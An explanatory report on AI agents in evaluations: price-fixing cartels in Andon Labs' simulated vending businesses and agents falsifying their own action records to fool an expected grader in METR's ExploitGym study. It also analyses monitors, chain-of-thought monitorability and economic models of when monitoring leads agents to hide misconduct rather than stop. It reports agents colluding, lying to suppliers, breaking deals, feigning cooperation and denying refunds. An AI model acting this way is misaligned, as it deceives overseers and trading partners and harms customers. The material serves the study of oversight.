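# Price Collusion and Concealment from Monitors by AI Agents in Tests

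## What the reports describe and the terms needed to read them

In 2026, evaluators reported two kinds of misconduct by AI agents in tests, price collusion and concealment. An agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task, such as running a shop or finding a flaw in software. Some agents running simulated businesses agreed on prices with their rivals. In other tests, some agents hid their own rule-breaking from the systems that checked their work.

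Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives an example of the pricing behaviour. Andon Labs, a company that tests models by giving them businesses to run, had put Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in charge of a simulated vending machine. At one point in its reasoning, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered proposing a price-fixing agreement to a rival called Owen, reasoning that the deal could pass as "market stabilization". Andon Labs reports that the model then pursued the idea.

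The example of concealment comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examined about 1,300 transcripts of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test. In at least 96, the agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The falsifications METR found were small trials. When the agents stated a purpose, it was to fool the automated program they expected to grade them.

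These cases come from different tests, with different developers and tasks. In both, the agents were working towards a score. Pursuing that score may have caused both behaviours, but two anecdotes are not enough to establish whether it did.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to an ordinary program, which starts by giving the model an instruction and a list of tools. The model writes its reasoning and then a request to use a tool, for example to send an email. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends the full text back to the model. This loop repeats until the task ends or the budget runs out. The model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. The transcript is the saved text of the whole run.

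In the single-player test in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It is instructed to maximise its profits and told that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its location. It can search the internet for suppliers, email them, move stock from storage to the machine, and keep notes and reminders. Some suppliers try to exploit it, and customers may demand refunds. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, gives one headline figure for each model, which is its final balance averaged over five runs. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They may trade and cooperate with each other, but Andon scores each one separately.

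The scorer is the program that decides whether an agent has passed its task. In the vending tests, it does little more than read a bank balance. The balance is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how the agent earned the money, so a dollar earned through a cartel counts as much as one earned through good purchasing.

The cybersecurity test, ExploitGym, is scored differently. The agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The agents believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag, and they tried to deceive it. According to METR, OpenAI had not built that check. An explanation of an agent's actions therefore has to start from what the agent believed about its scorer, even if that belief was wrong.

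### What a monitor can see

A monitor is a person or program that reviews an agent's actions, its reasoning or both to catch misconduct during a task. A scorer determines whether the agent passed. One program can do both jobs, and the ExploitGym agents expected theirs to do both.

The monitor is very often itself an AI model. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes this as a common approach that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use during training, evaluation and deployment. One reason is the amount of text to review. Many of the ExploitGym transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and METR's investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent under review,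 and one summarised a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive.

How much a monitor can detect depends on the information it receives. A log of actions shows which emails the agent sent and which commands it ran. A log that the agent cannot alter is good evidence of what the agent did, but much weaker evidence of why. For example, an agent that raises its soda price after a rival does may be covering a higher delivery cost or signalling that it will not undercut the rival, and the log would show the same action in either case.

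The chain of thought can show why an agent acted as it did. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperformed monitors limited to actions, and that longer chains were typically easier to monitor. It describes leading models as "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable". *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and research groups, recommends investment in chain-of-thought monitoring because the text may reveal an intent to misbehave. It warns that some misbehaviour will still go unnoticed, and that changes in how developers build models could make the reasoning less revealing.

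An agent's stated reasoning may also not be what produced its action. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of agents that trade in financial markets, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat an agent's explanation as a claim to test. Like auditors, they rank evidence from outside the agent above the agent's account of itself. In their hypothetical example, the agent counts 3,000 shares but the broker's statement shows 2,800. They trust the statement because the agent could not have changed it.

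On this view, an action log would normally rank above a chain of thought. In the ExploitGym case, however, the agents had tampered with some of their logs but seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning, where they often stated their aims openly. So the type of record matters less than whether the agent could change it and wanted to.

The final report, the agent's own summary of its work, is the easiest thing to monitor but leaves out the most. A researcher who posts as peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes skimming runs that a grader had marked as cheating and suspecting that the grader was wrong, because what Claude Fable 5.2 wrote about its work seemed honest. On closer inspection, the numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions differed materially from those in its code. The researcher calls this work, done in a couple of days,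 very tentative.

A final answer can also mislead by being short. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) covers small models that pass text through the same layers several times. On these models, monitors that saw only the final answer did much worse than monitors that saw the reasoning. In some selected examples, the answer had become shorter or lost its explanation, so a monitor had less information to use.

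### Agreement and parallel pricing

Economists usually judge whether prices are too high by comparing them with the competitive price, at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round. They call this the one-shot Nash equilibrium. A price above it is supracompetitive.

Suppose two competing vending machines stand side by side, and each can of soda costs $1 to stock. Each machine sells ten cans a day, minus two for every dollar of its own price, plus one for every dollar of the other machine's price. If both charge $4, each sells six cans and makes a daily profit of $18. Neither can make more by changing its price alone, since its profit would fall to $17.50 at either $3.50 or $4.50. So $4 is the competitive price in this example, even though it is well above cost. If both charged $5.50, each would sell an average of 4.5 cans a day and make $20.25.

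The sellers could end up charging customers the same $5.50 through either explicit or tacit collusion. In explicit collusion, rivals agree in messages to fix prices or divide a market. For example, one agent emails the other to propose the price, and the other accepts. In tacit collusion, the sellers have no agreement, but each keeps its price high by responding to the other's prices, for instance because it expects the other to match any cut with a cut of its own.

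The law nonetheless treats the two differently. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between firms that restrict competition, as well as "concerted practices", which include coordination short of a full agreement. Both rules require some communication between the firms. The reason is partly practical. A seller in a small market can't avoid noticing what its rivals charge. A court that punished it for taking those prices into account would have to order it to ignore them when setting its own price, or set the price itself.

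In *Brooke Group* (1993), the US Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". The European Court of Justice held in *Wood Pulp* the same year that parallel prices do not prove a concerted practice unless coordination is the only plausible explanation. Parallel high prices alone are usually lawful, though they can support a case when there is other evidence of an agreement.

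An agent that fixes prices in a vending machine simulation overcharges no real customers and breaks no competition law. The distinction between explicit and tacit collusion still matters to evaluators, because they can read an emailed proposal to fix prices but must infer tacit collusion from the prices themselves. To do that, they need to know or calculate the competitive price.

Some reports use "collude" more broadly. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (von Arx and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents that worked together to do better on a task in ways their developers had not intended, such as sharing answers on a public wiki. Collusion in this sense does not involve prices, so a finding of it is not evidence of price collusion.

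### Concealment, error, silence and lies to trading partners

Concealment is an act or omission meant to keep a monitor, a scorer or a person from learning what the agent did. The definition requires intent, so it excludes mistakes. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) points out that models misremember prices all the time. It therefore counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model when it wrote the statement, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. The second condition is more convincing. A model can overlook a figure in a very long text, so the first may count some honest mistakes as lies.

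METR searched its ExploitGym transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to the misconduct around them. It found between three and six, and none of them followed through. One reasoned that reporting was not its task, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone. This failure to report is worrying, but it would count as concealment only if the agents had kept quiet so that nobody would find out.

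The reports also describe lies to trading partners. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that the price was $1.00. This is deception in the ordinary sense, but it hides nothing from a monitor, because the transcript contains both the email and the true price. It also doesn't imply that the model is willing to fix prices. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times in the same set of tests.

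Grok 4.7, a model from xAI, hid duplicate shipments from its suppliers but wrote in its notes that doing so was its policy, so any monitor who read the notes could learn of it. A claim that an agent "hid" something is therefore incomplete unless it is clear from whom. The falsified ExploitGym records concealed information from a scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs of agents reasoning about how to escape detection by humans.

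### Capability, propensity and the kinds of evidence

A model's capability is what it can do when told to, and its propensity is what it tends to do without being told. Researchers learn about capability if they order a model to hide something from a monitor and it succeeds, and about propensity if they give it an ordinary job and it hides something anyway. A model may be able to deceive well but never do it, or may try often and do it badly. When Andon Labs tried to get Fable 5 to commit insurance fraud in the simulation, it refused, but the refusal is little evidence of whether it could have done so.

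Propensity is also harder to measure if the model suspects that it is in a test. This recognition, whether or not the model states it, is called evaluation awareness. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the pseudonymous author cheema (2026) distinguishes it from what cheema calls evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being evaluated. Fable 5's remark "even in a simulation" is stated evaluation awareness, but the remark alone does not show whether Fable 5 would have acted differently in a real shop.

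Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Economic theory can explain why a profit-seeking agent might fix prices or hide that it does, but it doesn't show that any agent does so. Business simulations show how agents with considerable freedom behave over long runs, but the runs are few and many things vary at once. Controlled pricing experiments simplify the market so that researchers can change one feature, such as the presence of oversight, and compare the results. Concealment tests give an agent something it might have reason to hide and record whether it does. Incident investigators start from misconduct that nobody had planned to study and reconstruct it from whatever records survive. Observations of deployed systems are the most direct evidence of real conduct, but they also depend on good records, and Ren and colleagues found no study of trading agents that recorded everything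 needed to reconstruct a single decision.

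## Why profit-seeking agents might fix prices, and what being watched changes

Sellers that agree on a high price all earn more than they would by competing, but any one of them can earn even more by undercutting the rest while they keep to the agreement. Economists study this problem as a repeated game, in which the same sellers set prices in every round and can react to earlier rounds. The theory gives a condition for when an agreement lasts, which applies to both explicit and tacit collusion because it depends on the sellers' profits and not on whether they sent each other messages.

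### When a price agreement holds

Let C be one seller's profit per round while everyone cooperates, D its profit in the round when it undercuts the others, and N its profit per round after the agreement collapses. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the seller values the next round's profit compared with this round's. At δ = 0.9, a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now.

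Suppose the other sellers would answer any undercutting by returning to the competitive price for good. A seller that keeps to the agreement then earns C + δC + δ²C + …, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). A seller that undercuts earns D once and N in every later round, which is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Keeping to the agreement is at least as good if

C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

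δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

The numerator is the one-off gain from cheating. The threshold rises with that gain and falls as the loss from the collapse grows. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this condition for two sellers and use it to predict how pricing agents will behave.

In a simulation Reece (2026) describes, three AI agents bought drinks at $1.50 and one proposed a floor of $2.15, then charged $2.14. A worked example using these prices assumes that 100 buyers come each day, all take the cheapest drink, and split evenly if prices are equal. At the agreed floor, each seller makes 65 cents per drink from a third of the buyers, so C is about $21.67. A seller that undercuts makes 64 cents per drink from all 100, so D is $64. After the agreement collapses, competition pushes the price down to roughly cost, so N is near 0. The threshold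 is (64 − 21.67)/64, or about 0.66.

Sellers that compete every day easily meet this condition. Cheating would be profitable only if a seller valued tomorrow's dollar at less than 66 cents today, which amounts to an interest rate of about 50% a day. An agent trying to maximise its profit over many months should therefore keep to the floor, provided it expects its rivals to start retaliating the next day and never stop. If they need a week to react, the cheater collects $64 a day for seven days and the daily threshold rises from 0.66 to 0.94. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, conclude for this reason that frequent price changes make collusion easier.

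The assumption that every buyer takes the cheapest drink also makes cheating look unusually tempting. With the two soda machines described earlier, a price cut attracts only some of the rival's customers. If both charge $5.50, each makes $20.25 a day. A cheater makes the most, $22.78, by charging about $4.38. After collusion collapses, each makes $18, so the threshold is only 0.53.

### Why a known last day matters

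The condition assumes that there may always be another round. An agent that knows its business will run for exactly one year has no future profits to protect on day 365, so it undercuts its rivals. They can work this out, and they undercut too. On day 364, the sellers therefore know that the next day's price will be competitive whatever they do, so they have no reason to keep prices high that day either. The same argument applies to day 363 and every day before it, so in theory the agreement never starts.

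This argument requires each seller to reason back through the whole year and be confident that its rivals have done the same. If a seller suspects that a rival will hold $2.15 for as long as everyone else does, it can profit by charging the same price until late in the year. So months of high prices in a simulation with a fixed end date would not show that the agents were bad at reasoning. An uncertain end also weakens the argument. If each day has a 1% chance of being the last, a seller that otherwise cares equally about today and tomorrow behaves as if its discount factor were 0.99, well above the threshold.

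### What messages, punishment and more sellers change

Messages do not appear in the condition, and an email promising to charge $2.15 does not change C, D or N. Messages can, however, help the sellers settle on a price. In the vending example, floors of $1.80, $2.15 and $2.50 all have a threshold of about 0.66, so the theory gives no reason to expect one over another. Ivaldi and colleagues make the general point that theory identifies outcomes that could last but gives little guidance on which one an industry will reach. Messages can also settle what counts as cheating. Sellers with only a tacit understanding may disagree, for instance, about whether a Christmas promotion breaks it.

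A proposal to collude can also be a trick or an empty offer. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) let AI traders send one message per round. The traders mostly proposed acting together, but none threatened to punish a defector or punished one.

According to Ivaldi and colleagues, punishment must cost the cheater more than it gained by cheating, and the other sellers must be willing to carry it out. Sellers would readily return to the competitive price, since none can gain by being the only one to leave that price. A price war below cost would hurt the cheater more, but it would also hurt the punishers, who would need some later benefit to make it worthwhile.

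The other sellers must also notice the cut. Keppo and colleagues show that if they detect it only with probability ρ, the threshold becomes (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N)). In the vending example, a 50% chance of detection raises it from 0.66 to 0.80. Where prices are secret, a seller with no customers can't tell whether a rival cheated or demand was low that day. In one model that Ivaldi and colleagues review, the sellers start a price war after any such day, even if nobody cheated, because otherwise every cheater could blame low demand. A period of low prices therefore doesn't prove that the sellers had no understanding to keep prices high.

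Adding sellers makes collusion harder because each seller's share of the cooperative profit shrinks, while the profit from undercutting everyone stays the same. With the vending numbers, the threshold is 0.49 for two sellers, 0.66 for three and 0.80 for five. If the undercut is negligibly small, the threshold for n sellers is 1 − 1/n. A larger group may also find it harder to agree on a price, though Ivaldi and colleagues note that economists have studied this less.

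### What a high price can prove

Researchers usually report how high prices are with an index:

(p − competitive price)/(monopoly price − competitive price)

Here p is the observed price, and the monopoly price is the one that maximises the sellers' combined profit. The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. For the two soda machines, those prices are $4 and $5.50, so a price of $4.75 scores 0.5. In one of Keppo and colleagues' experiments, the competitive price was $1.47, the monopoly price was $1.92 and the average observed price was $1.80, so the index was about 0.73. That average was also 22% above the competitive price, so a reader comparing studies has to check which measure each study uses.

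Calculating the index also requires knowing the demand. In the vending example, 100 buyers turn up whatever the price, so there is no monopoly price and the index can't be calculated.

Even an accurate index cannot establish collusion. Imagine two pairs of soda sellers, all charging $5.50. In the first pair, each seller would respond to a price cut with a cut large enough to make the first one unprofitable. In the second pair, each seller uses a fixed markup and never looks at its rival's price, so nobody is enforcing the high price, and either seller could drop to $4.38 and keep the extra profit. Tran and Yu argue that collusion is defined by how sellers would react to a deviation, which price data can't reveal if nobody deviates. The difference matters because a seller that misreads its market needs a different remedy from a cartel.

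Very high prices may be evidence against collusion. In Tran and Yu's study, an untrained small model set prices far above what a monopolist would choose (an index of about 13) and earned less than it would have under competition.

A better test is to force one seller to cut its price and see what the others do. They should respond somewhat even without collusion. In the soda example, a seller that cares only about today's profit lowers its own price by 25 cents for every dollar its rival cuts. Punishment is a response larger than this that makes the original cut unprofitable. Some controlled experiments on pricing agents test for it directly. A single forced cut can fail to trigger punishment from a seller that punishes only large or repeated cuts, so a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one.

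### How watching can lead to hiding

Much like a police force, a cartel must find out who is breaking its rules and punish them. The economist Gary Becker made this comparison in his essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), where he described a firm that undercuts its partners as committing an "offense" against the collusion. His main subject was ordinary law enforcement. He assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from doing so than from the alternatives, given the chance of punishment. The same reasoning gives a simple model of an agent under a monitor.

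Suppose breaking a rule earns the agent 40 points, which it keeps even if caught, and the penalty for being caught is 100 points. If the monitor catches a share p of open offences, an offence is worth 40 − 100p points on average. Complying is worth 0, so an agent that can only offend openly will comply once p is above 40%.

Suppose the agent can hide an offence, and that hiding it subtracts 10 points and cuts the chance of detection by 60%. A hidden offence is then worth 40 − 10 − 100 × 0.4p, or 30 − 40p.

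| Chance of catching an open offence | Offend openly | Offend and hide | Comply | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 26 | 0 | Offend openly |
| 50% | −10 | 10 | 0 | Offend and hide |
| 80% | −40 | −2 | 0 | Comply |

The agent misbehaves openly until p passes about 17% and complies only above 75%. Between those values, monitoring leads it to hide its misconduct rather than stop. From 40% to 75%, monitoring would have stopped the misconduct if the agent had been unable to hide it.

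The monitor's records could be misleading. At p = 16%, the agent offends openly and the monitor catches 16 of every 100 offences. If better monitoring raises p to 20%, the agent begins to hide and the monitor catches only 8. Anyone counting the catches would think misconduct had halved, although the agent offended just as often. Langlais reaches a related result for law enforcement, where tougher policies can lead to fewer arrests while offenders commit more crimes.

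Raising the penalty to 200 points makes the agent comply once p passes 37.5%, but it also makes the agent start hiding at about 8%. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that the cost of such hiding can make the highest possible fine a poor choice. Making hiding less effective may be more useful. With the original penalty, hiding is never worthwhile if it cuts the chance of detection by less than a quarter, which is one argument for keeping logs that an agent cannot alter.

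*Crime and punishment* (Jensen, Kvaløy and colleagues, 2013) models cartel firms that choose both how much to overcharge and how much to spend on avoiding detection. A leniency programme reduces the fine for a firm that reports the cartel. A higher fine makes staying in the cartel less attractive than reporting it, so the cartel spends more on hiding to keep its members from reporting. Because detection is then less likely, a larger overcharge becomes worthwhile, and the higher fine can therefore raise prices. This happens only with a leniency programme, and a fine that rises more steeply with the overcharge has the intended effect.

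### Whether agents weigh penalties

All of this assumes an agent that weighs the chance and size of a penalty against the gain. Such an agent would act on the chance it believes in, so even a check that doesn't exist, like the one the ExploitGym agents expected, could make hiding worthwhile. The evidence is mixed on whether language models weigh penalties at all.

In *Law in Silico* (2025), a language model simulated the inhabitants of several countries, who committed fewer crimes when they expected harsher punishment. This may show only that the model can reproduce how people respond to punishment. In *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), agents in a simulated society faced sanctions that were enforced within the simulation, and most of those sanctioned offended again. The median time to the next crime was one game hour. However, one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions, so this is mainly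 evidence about that agent.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) reports a more direct test. Twelve models chose a supplier under a rule requiring certified vendors, the cheapest of which cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. On Becker's account, an agent that faces no penalty should ignore the rule, and adding a penalty should never reduce compliance. Yet when the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the prompt also mentioned a small chance of an audit and a $2,400 fine, compliance fell in seven of the twelve. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%, while five models stayed at 100%.

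The drop doesn't quite rule out that the models are weighing the likely penalty. A model might assume that a command with no stated penalty carries a stiff one, then change its mind when it learns the penalty is weak. It could also be treating the fine as a price for permission, which is closer to how Okamoto and colleagues interpret it. Either way, the models differ too much for one deterrence curve to describe them all.

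Training may matter as much as an agent's reasoning during a task. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small models against a scoring program that scored some bad answers too highly, and used random audits to penalize the excess. They kept the expected penalty constant, so Becker's model would predict equal deterrence for risk-neutral agents. Instead, frequent audits with small penalties improved the answers, while rare audits with large penalties did barely better than no audits. This is plausibly because a model in training learns from the penalties it receives, and rare audits produce few of them. When the audits targeted answers above a fixed threshold, Wang and colleagues found slightly more answers than expected just below it. They treat this as only a first sign of evasion, but it suggests that training could teach a model to avoid audits without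 the model calculating its chance of being caught.

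## Simulated vending businesses

Most reports of AI agents fixing prices on their own initiative come from Andon Labs' vending simulations. The agents run a whole business, so colluding with a rival is only one of many things they might try. This makes the results more realistic than those from games where agents only set prices, but also harder to interpret.

### The task and its instructions

In Vending-Bench 2, the agent plays Charles Paxton, who runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a fictional company called Vendings and Stuff. Andon Labs tells the agent that it is "an autonomous AI agent designed to manage a vending machine business" and instructs it, "Your primary goal is to maximize profits and your bank account balance". The agent starts with $500 and is scored only on its balance after one simulated year, so unsold soda adds nothing to its score.

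Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. A run ends early if the agent fails to pay its daily fee for more than ten days in a row. Even honest suppliers bargain hard, so an agent can save a lot of money by inventing a cheaper offer from another supplier.

In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, the agents can email each other, trade goods and send money. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, reports that the agents in the July 2026 round knew their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. The agents could also complain to the management. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), the management never intervened and answered every complaint with the same automatic message, which did not promise any action.

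At least one version of the Arena instruction also threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown. *Andon Labs*, a reference page about the company, quotes the version used for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in which the threat comes after the sentence "You are competing against other agents managing their own vending machines".

That threat changes the incentives described by the theory of repeated games, which assumes that each seller cares only about its own profit. In the earlier worked example, three sellers that keep to a $2.15 floor all earn the same, so none gets ahead. A seller that undercuts to $2.14 takes every customer and earns $64 more than each rival that day. An agent that wants to rank first therefore has a reason to agree to a floor and then break it, unless it already leads and equal profits would keep it in first place.

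### Early cartels, February to May 2026

Andon first reported a cartel in February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, the model recruited all three of its Arena rivals to a price-fixing scheme, and they agreed on prices of $2.50 and $3.00. Futurism also reported the cartel. In its solo runs, Opus 4.6 averaged $8,018.

The same model deceived people outside the cartel. It told one supplier that it was a loyal and exclusive customer, though it was also ordering from others, and got a 40% discount. In its review of the year, it listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies. According to notes by AI Engineer (2026) on a talk by Andon's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, the Opus 4.6 runs shifted the team's attention from how much agents earned to how they earned it.

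In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena. According to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-5.5 had used clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman had an obvious interest in that comparison, but Andon Labs' own account matches it. The lab found that the prices GPT-5.5 cited to suppliers were accurate, and it lists Opus 4.7 among the models that created cartels.

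Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. It no longer showed the other deceptive behaviour that Andon had seen in recent Claude models. Its reasoning about one proposal included the question, "is this 'collusion' something I'd get reported for?" The reasoning also mentioned that agents had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, but that the rules did not seem to forbid coordinating prices. Opus 4.8 then accepted the proposal by email and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%.

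The model called this "tacit price coordination", but an agreement made by email is explicit collusion. The 34% is the increase over the model's earlier prices, not over the competitive price, so it isn't comparable to results from controlled pricing experiments.

Opus 4.8 also tried to enforce its agreements by frequently threatening rivals with a price war if they didn't keep to the agreed price. It warned one that "Eastport would bleed out first in a race to the bottom". Tran and Yu's AI traders never made such threats, so the vending agents came closer to a working cartel.

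Some of Opus 4.8's high prices had a different cause. It sometimes priced Coke well above its competitors' prices and refused to lower the price even after sales had stopped, calling this "premium positioning". This was a mistake, because Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option. Anyone looking only at the prices could have mistaken it for an attempt to maintain a cartel.

### Fable 5 in June

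Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5 started every price cartel in its five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude but never issued one, and GPT-5.5 never accepted. A model may therefore join cartels without proposing them, so how often it colludes depends partly on its rivals. Opus 4.8 might not have colluded at all in a game with no model like Fable 5.

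In the run where Fable 5 first rejected price-fixing and later pursued it, it expected the agreement to have "plausible deniability" and reasoned that "the worst case is he ignores the proposal". This worst case did not include being caught and punished. It also wrote that it was unsure whether explicit coordination would violate competition rules. In another case, it described a plan as "technically collusion, which is risky, but the payoff could be significant", and went ahead.

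The phrase "plausible deniability" suggests that Fable 5 had thought about how the agreement would look to somebody else. It does not establish concealment from a monitor, because Fable 5 wrote the plan in reasoning that Andon could read. The model may have been thinking of a regulator within the simulation or of the management.

Andon also compared the models in other business simulations it uses internally. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which may explain the difference. But Andon reports that Fable 5's rate of coordination emails was still more than double Opus 4.8's after adjusting for volume.

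The volume of email alone could account for the gap in cartel rates between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Opus 4.8 formed no cartel in 8 of its 12 runs. If every email had the same independent chance of starting a cartel, an agent that sent six times as many would avoid one in only (8/12)⁶, or about 9%, of its runs. It would form one in the other 91%, which is more than the 75% observed for Fable 5. This estimate is rough, because emails in the same run are not independent and the sixfold figure may not apply to these simulations.

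Fable 5 used other tactics that do not count as price-fixing but may have similar effects. It planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It also told a supplier about a lower quote that did not exist. However, it refused to commit insurance fraud. Andon speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily others could detect the misconduct.

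### Broken agreements in July

In the July round, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The prices in the earlier worked example come from this round. According to TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the $2.15 floor and then charged $2.14. Opus 5 accused GPT-5.6 Sol of manipulation but did not report it. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, GPT-5.6 Sol asked management to punish Opus 5.

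Opus 5 then proposed that the agents divide the market by selling different products. It turned down another price floor because it judged that the agreement could violate the Sherman Act. It also offered a truce in the price war, but in its private reasoning it planned to appear cooperative and keep undercutting on the highest-margin products. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 again proposed floors or product splits after recognising the legal problem.

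Across all runs, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 broke one agreement with Kimi K3 and did not tell it for a week, during which Kimi K3 faced low prices from both competitors.

These counts measure bad faith towards other agents, not harm to customers. A seller that breaks a price agreement makes drinks cheaper, so the simulated customers would have been worse off if Opus 5 had kept its agreements. The counts also depend on how many agreements each model made. A model that breaks its only agreement has a lower count than one that breaks 11 out of 50, even though it breaks a larger share, and a model that refuses every deal has a count of zero.

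The number of games in which a model colluded is a better measure of collusion. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. The agreements kept failing, although in theory sellers that compete every day could easily have sustained a price floor. They may have failed because the agents were competing for first place, or because the agents never expected each other to keep to the deal.

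Opus 5 also started a wholesale business without being told to, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It invented rival quotes when it bargained with suppliers. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty.

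In the Arena, Opus 5 ended with about $7,000, second to GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400, while Kimi K3 had about $3,200. Some press accounts instead give Opus 5's average over five solo runs, $11,182. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that figure as the highest average balance in the competition, and TechRepublic also attaches it to competitive play. Opus 5 had no rivals to collude with in the solo runs, so the error wrongly suggests that collusion produced its record balance.

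### No collusion, but lies to suppliers, in September

By September 2026, Andon Labs had also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra had the highest solo average on the benchmark, about $15,515, and Andon reports that it never lied. Fable 5.1 averaged $5,422.

On 24 September, Andon published results for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. Each model ran six times alone, and the three then competed against each other in four Arena games. None colluded. The repeated rejections of collusion mentioned earlier show that Opus 5.5 recognized the option.

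All three of them deceived suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. It also said the distributor had supplied it for months, when it had been about three weeks. For the $1.00 sodas described earlier, Opus 5.5 falsely quoted a discounted price that it had requested from its current supplier but not received. The new supplier matched the false quote.

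Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler that charged $2.55 to match a price of $2.45. Two steps later, it told another supplier that the first one charged $2.45. Grok 4.7 also lied to its rivals and refused most refunds. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon had seen lie to suppliers. It kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock after promising to withdraw it.

Lying to a supplier and fixing prices with a rival both raise profits, so an agent that cared only about its balance would have reason to do both. Opus 5.5 lied to a supplier but repeatedly refused to fix prices. Neither a general willingness to break rules for money nor general honesty explains this. Price-fixing is a well-known crime, while many people regard bluffing about a competing offer as part of bargaining, and the models may have learned the same distinction. Grok's duplicate shipments and GPT-6 Sol's unpaid goods are harder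 to excuse as bargaining.

Andon Labs has since started *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models invent their own online businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. The businesses on display, which include a funeral programme printer and a translation service, had all lost money. They sell mostly unrelated products, so they have few direct competitors in the benchmark to fix prices with.

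### Whether collusion paid

A successful cartel should bring its members closer to a monopolist's profits. The solo runs show roughly what each model earns without rivals, although the Arena agents also share a location and its customers. The table compares the averages Andon reported, with the July Arena figures rounded.

| Model | Solo average | Arena average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | −37% |
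| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | −23% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Opus 5 joined cartels in every game and lost the most relative to its solo result, while Opus 5.5 refused to collude and lost the least. The two models faced different rivals, so these results don't prove that collusion was a bad strategy, but they also don't suggest that the July cartels were profitable.

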